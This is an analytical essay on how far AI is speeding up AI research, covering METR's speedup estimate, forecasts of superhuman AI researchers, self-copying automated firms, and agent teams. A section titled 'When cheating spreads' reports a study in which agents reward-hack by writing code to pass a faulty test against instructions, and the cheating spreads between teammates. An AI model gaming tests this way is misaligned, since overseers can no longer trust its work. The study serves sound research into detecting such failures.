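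AI wrote most of the code at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so if that alone were enough to double a lab's pace, Google DeepMind's pace should have doubled too. How much people still have to steer the AI may matter more than how much of the code it writes. But Google's 88% is a share of code changes and Anthropic's 26% is a share of R&D work, so the figures can't be used to tell which company had automated more. The two companies also measured their progress on separate indexes, and no outside group has described a similar examination of Google's records.

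Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, later gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The work behind those gains may have come too late to affect the October figures. AI could also have contributed a large part of the progress while the pace stayed steady, for instance if ideas were getting harder to find. His remark is weaker evidence than the index because he gave no measurement.

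### Five months ahead of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply because of METR's estimate. Lifland and colleagues calculate that Anthropic's AI progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate of 1.9, or about 0.7, to 1 reproduces their figure. They conclude that AI's contribution is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the scenario's 2025 predictions had come true more slowly than expected.

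This 1.7 is an overall speedup, while the multiplier of 5 that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the superhuman coder covers only software, so the two can't be compared directly. If half of progress comes from training compute, as *AI 2027* assumed, an overall speedup of 1.7 means software is improving 2.4 times as fast. If a third does, as Greenblatt thinks, software is improving about twice as fast. Either way, on a logarithmic scale, Anthropic is about halfway between no speedup and the fivefold speedup predicted for the superhuman coder.

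The size of the lead also depends on this conversion. In the scenario, the coder arrives in March 2027, five months after the period METR assessed, and its multiplier of 5 would convert to an overall speedup of 3. The scenario's speedup should therefore pass 1.7 before March, which would make Anthropic's lead shorter than five months.

Anthropic also hasn't shown that it has a superhuman coder. The original definition requires a 30-fold advantage over human engineers in both speed and numbers, which can't be inferred from the share of code that AI writes. A lab's agents could write 90% of its code while being no faster than its best engineer, or while needing an engineer to correct them every hour.

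The newer automated coder milestone is harder to rule out. Kokotajlo had guessed that engineers would be coding about 20 times faster with AI when it arrived. The third quarter's figure of 45 would be well above that if every line were as useful as in 2024 and engineers still spent as much time coding. Neither is likely, so the figure doesn't show whether Anthropic has reached the milestone.

Lifland and colleagues therefore extended several different trends to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

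| What they extended | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste, at the recent rate of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's ratings of how automated its R&D is | Late 2027 |
| The growing gain in research speed from each benchmark point | July or December 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

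Most of the simple methods leave out further acceleration from automation, which is one reason the full model gives an earlier date. When Lifland and colleagues also required the full model's runs to match a smaller speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later. All the forecasters on the team now think the milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

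The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't five independent pieces of evidence. All of them depend on data from one company, and several start from METR's estimate. Lifland and colleagues name the METR report as the biggest influence on their change of mind. If the true speedup from AI were 1.3, or if most of Anthropic's jump came from reasoning training, much of the table would change in the same direction.

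### What each side can claim

People who treat the whole lab as the unit can point out that the gains are much smaller for the lab than for a single role. Anthropic's engineers contribute 45 times as much code and feel 12 times faster, but the company's models improve only about twice as fast. Google DeepMind had AI writing most of its code and found no significant acceleration. Anthropic's trouble with code review also fits this view, since automating code writing left human reviewers holding up the work.

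Defenders of role milestones can reply that the lab sped up before AI had fully taken over even one role, and sooner than the more cautious models predicted. Less than three months before the November update, Lifland and colleagues used a model that includes experiment compute and diminishing returns to extra labour. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, it gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Greenblatt had expected an overall speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The ladder in *AI 2027* relied on guesswork but came closer on this point.

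It isn't clear that faster coding explains this speedup, though. By Greenblatt's formula, AI would have to make labour roughly 4 to 5 times faster to make overall progress 1.7 times faster. For a researcher who used to spend half their time coding, unlimited coding speed would at most double productivity if code can't replace other work at all, and at most quadruple it if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. So if METR is right, either extra code replaces other work quite well or AI is already helping with much more than code. Cotra estimates that the labour speedup at Anthropic may need to be around 10 times, which faster coding alone would be unlikely to produce. She compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

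The results also bear on how much compute will limit a lab with far more AI labour. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that they count against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. They don't test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that a shortage of compute will cap the speedup at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident. A lab working at twice its old speed is also still too slow to reveal such a cap.

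## Could AI teams replace a lab without filling its jobs one by one?

Even if much of a lab's ability lies in how its people work together, takeoff could still be fast. Companies grow slowly and are hard to copy because they consist of people. A company made of software could copy the teams that worked well, along with everything they had learned about working together. AI might then replace a lab with a different kind of organisation, without taking over the old jobs one by one.

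### A company that can copy itself

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), argues that most people focus on how clever each AI will be and overlook what AIs could do as a group. A company with one AI as good as its best engineer could run thousands of copies, all with the original's judgement and unwritten knowledge. It could also copy whole teams. Patel gives the example of a small, successful group like early SpaceX, which a company could set to work on a thousand projects at once.

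The members of a copied team would already know how to divide up their work and whose results to double-check. This is a good reply to the premise that AI can match individuals without learning how a lab works.

Copies could also merge what they learn. Patel imagines a central model called "mega-Sundar", after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai knows Google through reports and meetings, but mega-Sundar would learn from every engineering decision and customer conversation its copies took part in. The copies could pass on what they learned as written summaries, the internal numbers that models compute with, or direct changes to the central model's weights. They could also replace Google's 30,000 middle managers and review every change to the code. Probably nobody in the human lab had all the evidence about an idea such as the new attention method, but a leader that saw everything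 would.

Finally, automated firms could evolve. Patel borrows the writer Gwern Branwen's observation that excellent companies don't reproduce, because nobody can clone their staff and culture. An automated firm could copy its best departments and close the others.

Patel was only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. The essay also assumes AIs that can already do basically anything a person can, so it can't show that a lab could skip the role milestones. It is more relevant to what happens after those milestones. If Patel is right, little time would pass between AI that can do every job in a lab and AI that runs the lab better than people do.

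Copying only helps once a team is worth copying, though, and the first AI team to run a lab would have no predecessor. Patel concedes that planning inside a firm needs some outside measure of success, which for most companies is profit and loss. A lab can test some decisions on small models within a day, but it can judge others only after a large training run. If each run takes three months, the lab gets at most four rounds of trial and selection a year. This kind of evolution would quickly improve the parts of a lab that small experiments can test, and improve the rest much more slowly.

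*Looking back from 2041*, a scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a more gradual path. Corporations with no human workers appear in 2032, but most are gimmicks, and human boards do much of the managing. Over the next few years AI takes over the layers of management, while people keep some of the tasks that suit them. The scenario shows that someone can think about automation in terms of whole firms without expecting it to be sudden, though it isn't evidence of what will happen.

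### One leader or many

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) also expect AI to advance through organisation, but they reject the idea of a single mind that takes in everything. In their *Science* essay, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new kinds of groups, not from better individual brains. This is close to distributed cognition, applied to history. For example, a Sumerian scribe who helped run a grain accounting system didn't understand what it did for the economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than the scribe.

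Their evidence from AI concerns reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Models rewarded only for correct answers during training begin to write out their reasoning as a kind of debate, in which different points of view are questioned and checked against one another. Evans and his co-authors amplified this pattern and concluded that it accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems. This is weak evidence about organisations, because the voices in the debate share the same weights and information and don't have separate budgets to protect.

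Agents can already split into copies, hand out subtasks and combine the results. Evans and colleagues think that building institutions for agents deserves as much effort as building the agents. They compare these institutions to a courtroom, which works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined positions that different people can fill. In their view, then, agents would still have roles, but the institution would define them, and they needn't resemble any job in today's labs.

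They also want to build in conflict, for instance by having some AIs audit others. Patel hopes to remove most conflict, so that everything in the firm follows from "a single coherent vision". A lab organised Patel's way could decide faster, but if its leader misread a result, every copy might misread it too.

Evans and colleagues give no dates, and they expect people to remain part of these institutions. A lab built to their design might therefore advance very quickly and still never pass a test that requires it to run without its human staff.

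### Dozens of agents and one theorem

By late 2026, researchers had tested AI teams on several of a lab's tasks. The largest coordinated project was a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Claude agents translated a simplified version of his proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, starting on August 7, 2026.

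Mathematicians had been working on the same translation since 2024, in a community project led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London that was expected to take years. Dozens of agents finished in 11 days. They proved 30,300 smaller theorems and used all but 800 of them in the final proof. In this case AI did the work of an institution without first taking over its members' jobs one at a time.

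The agents' early attempts failed, however. Anthropic says they made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng and collaborators had designed at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group behind the platform, describes its central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Agents used the tree as a shared plan to decide what to prove next, and they could search plain-language descriptions of the theorems for something to reuse.

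This supports the institutional view, because capable agents needed a suitable way to organise their work. It also supports Patel, because the solution was easy to reuse. In a later experiment, agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions collaborated entirely through Prove2Me and formalised another well-known result, Vinogradov's three primes theorem, in three days.

People chose the theorem, supplied the proof to follow and designed the platform. Within that plan, the agents chose many of their own next steps, since Peng gave only occasional instructions during the run, such as to finish a particular theorem soon.

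Lean also made cooperation much easier than it is in a lab. Once Lean had accepted a theorem, any agent could build on it without worrying about mistakes in the proof. Lab findings can't be relied on in the same way, because a method that saves compute on a small model may fail on a large one. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant for the same work, thinks the result shows nothing new about mathematics but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. The result is also strong evidence about how well AI teams can carry out a large plan, but only weak evidence about how well they can choose one.

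### Choosing experiments, with and without a score

Choosing experiments is closer to the centre of a lab's work. Claude Opus 5.5 had a 2.3-fold advantage over the best human attempts on *TasteVal*, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. *TasteVal* fixed every problem in advance and used a program to score each solution, usually in under ten minutes.

On four of the eight tasks, the researchers also tested models with the scoring method and the data used to check progress hidden. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The experts had been able to see their scores, so the lower figure probably understates how the model would compare with people working under the same conditions. The drop isn't statistically significant with so few tasks, but it is about what one would expect if part of a model's research skill depends on someone else having defined success.

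When the score disappeared, the models built their own tests in almost every run, and Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden one. Labs constantly have to do similar work on a larger scale.

Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest human researchers measured how much scores varied by chance from run to run and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. One researcher with this habit can mislead a team, and in a firm made of copies of the same model, every researcher might have it.

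An AI judge also checked 540 of the models' final solutions for inventions, meaning structural components that didn't exist in the literature, and found none. The human experts' solutions contained none either, so this result is only weak evidence about whether AI could have the rare ideas that change a field.

Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.80 times as efficient as the experts when it carried out its own experiments, and 0.84 times as efficient when it left them to the separate coding agent. The difference is well within the margin of error, and the single agent cost about half as much. *AI 2027* separates its first two milestones by distinguishing between implementing experiments and choosing them. That distinction may have little to do with how best to organise the work when one AI can do both.

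### Running whole projects

Agents have also run small research projects from literature review to final result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and making things up, in small open models. For each behaviour, four agents surveyed earlier work. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and testing them in runs of about half an hour on a single chip.

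The agents posted their results and code to a shared forum, and a leaderboard ranked every method, so they could build on one another's work. Before training, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper that it couldn't change after seeing the result. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules. This is a small research institution with its own publications and referees, though people designed all of it.

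The best methods reduced all ten failures and worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers had each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours.

That comparison favours the agents. They could revise their methods after each test, while the researchers submitted ideas and never saw how those ideas performed. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the model's behaviour and preserved its general abilities, which left the agents little to beat. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest.

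More surprisingly, thirty runs that began from a researcher's idea did only about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. If this holds for larger projects, a lab might lose little by letting AI decide how to approach a problem once someone has defined it.

Before the agents started, people decided which behaviours counted as failures and built a set of three to five benchmarks to measure each one. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to others, so choosing a varied set was an important part of the research.

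A popular name for such problems is "number-go-up tasks". frmsaul (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that even if all of them were automated, people would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. Some questions are also hard to turn into a number, such as whether a safety method will keep working on smarter models.

### Judging proposals that nobody can score yet

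A research director usually has to judge a project before it has results to measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgment with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The task was to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers, and almost every other model was statistically hard to distinguish from chance. Even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then among the strongest models on general tests of agents, scored near chance.

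The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so the test is too small to rank them. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better, so a model that disagreed with the experts could have been right.

The human figure depends a lot on procedure. At first, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Agreement rose to 68% among the judgements that researchers felt strongly about, and to 77% when only proposals with clearly different scores were compared. The models judged alone, so part of the gap between their 60% and the researchers' 77% comes from comparing a single AI with people who had talked to a colleague. Evans and colleagues would presumably expect a group of AIs to do better than one, which would be easy to test.

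### When cheating spreads

Labs also need their members to catch bad work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. In the basic version, an agent had to solve a programming problem that had one faulty automated test. It could honestly report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test, or it could cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

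When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. A further experiment showed that this increase came from a sentence in the team's instructions, not from team membership itself. The sentence told agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Single agents who read it cheated in 30 of 68 cases (44%).

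Agents were more likely to cheat when they could see that a teammate had cheated. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

This is a problem for the firm Patel describes. Patel expects its AI employees to have no interests that conflict with the company's, and whatever one copy learns to reach all the rest. In these experiments, cheating spread through a shared record of teammates' work, which is also how good ideas would spread.

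Better rules can help prevent cheating. An auditor checking *TasteVal* found none in the final solutions of the newest models. *TasteVal* attributes this partly to careful instructions and tasks that are hard to exploit. In the Fermat project, an agent couldn't get a false theorem past Lean, whether or not another agent had already tried. AI teams can evidently do honest work under a reliable check, but it is much more doubtful that they can maintain honest standards themselves when the check is faulty.

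### What AI teams have and haven't done

| Function | What AI did | Who set the goal | How success was judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a large plan | Formalised a famous proof in 11 days | People | By machine |
| Choosing experiments | Used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts | People | By machine |
| Running small research projects | Beat researchers' untested ideas on seven problems | People | By machine, sometimes with an AI judge |
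| Judging proposals | Agreed with experts 60% of the time | People | By experts' preferences |
| Keeping one another honest | Often copied teammates' cheating | People | By machine, with a faulty test |

AI has performed the first three functions well, and in all three a person set the goal and a computer could check the result. It hasn't shown that it can do the last two reliably. None of these tests required AI to choose a lab's goals, divide chips among rival projects, or decide what to do when a large training run gives an unclear result.

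Even the newest models still struggle with work that has less clearly defined standards. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee. Epoch AI studies AI rather than building it, so the result is better evidence about loosely defined research work than about training models.

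Patel's defenders could reply that a lab needs only one goal from outside, such as building the most capable model it can, and that AI could work out the rest. To do so, an AI team would have to decide which directions deserve months of computing before it could know where they led. The nearest test of that ability is *TASTE*, on which most models did little better than chance. The Fermat agents chose which theorem to prove next, but Wiles's proof had already established which steps would lead to the goal, and no one has a similar guide to building the next frontier model.
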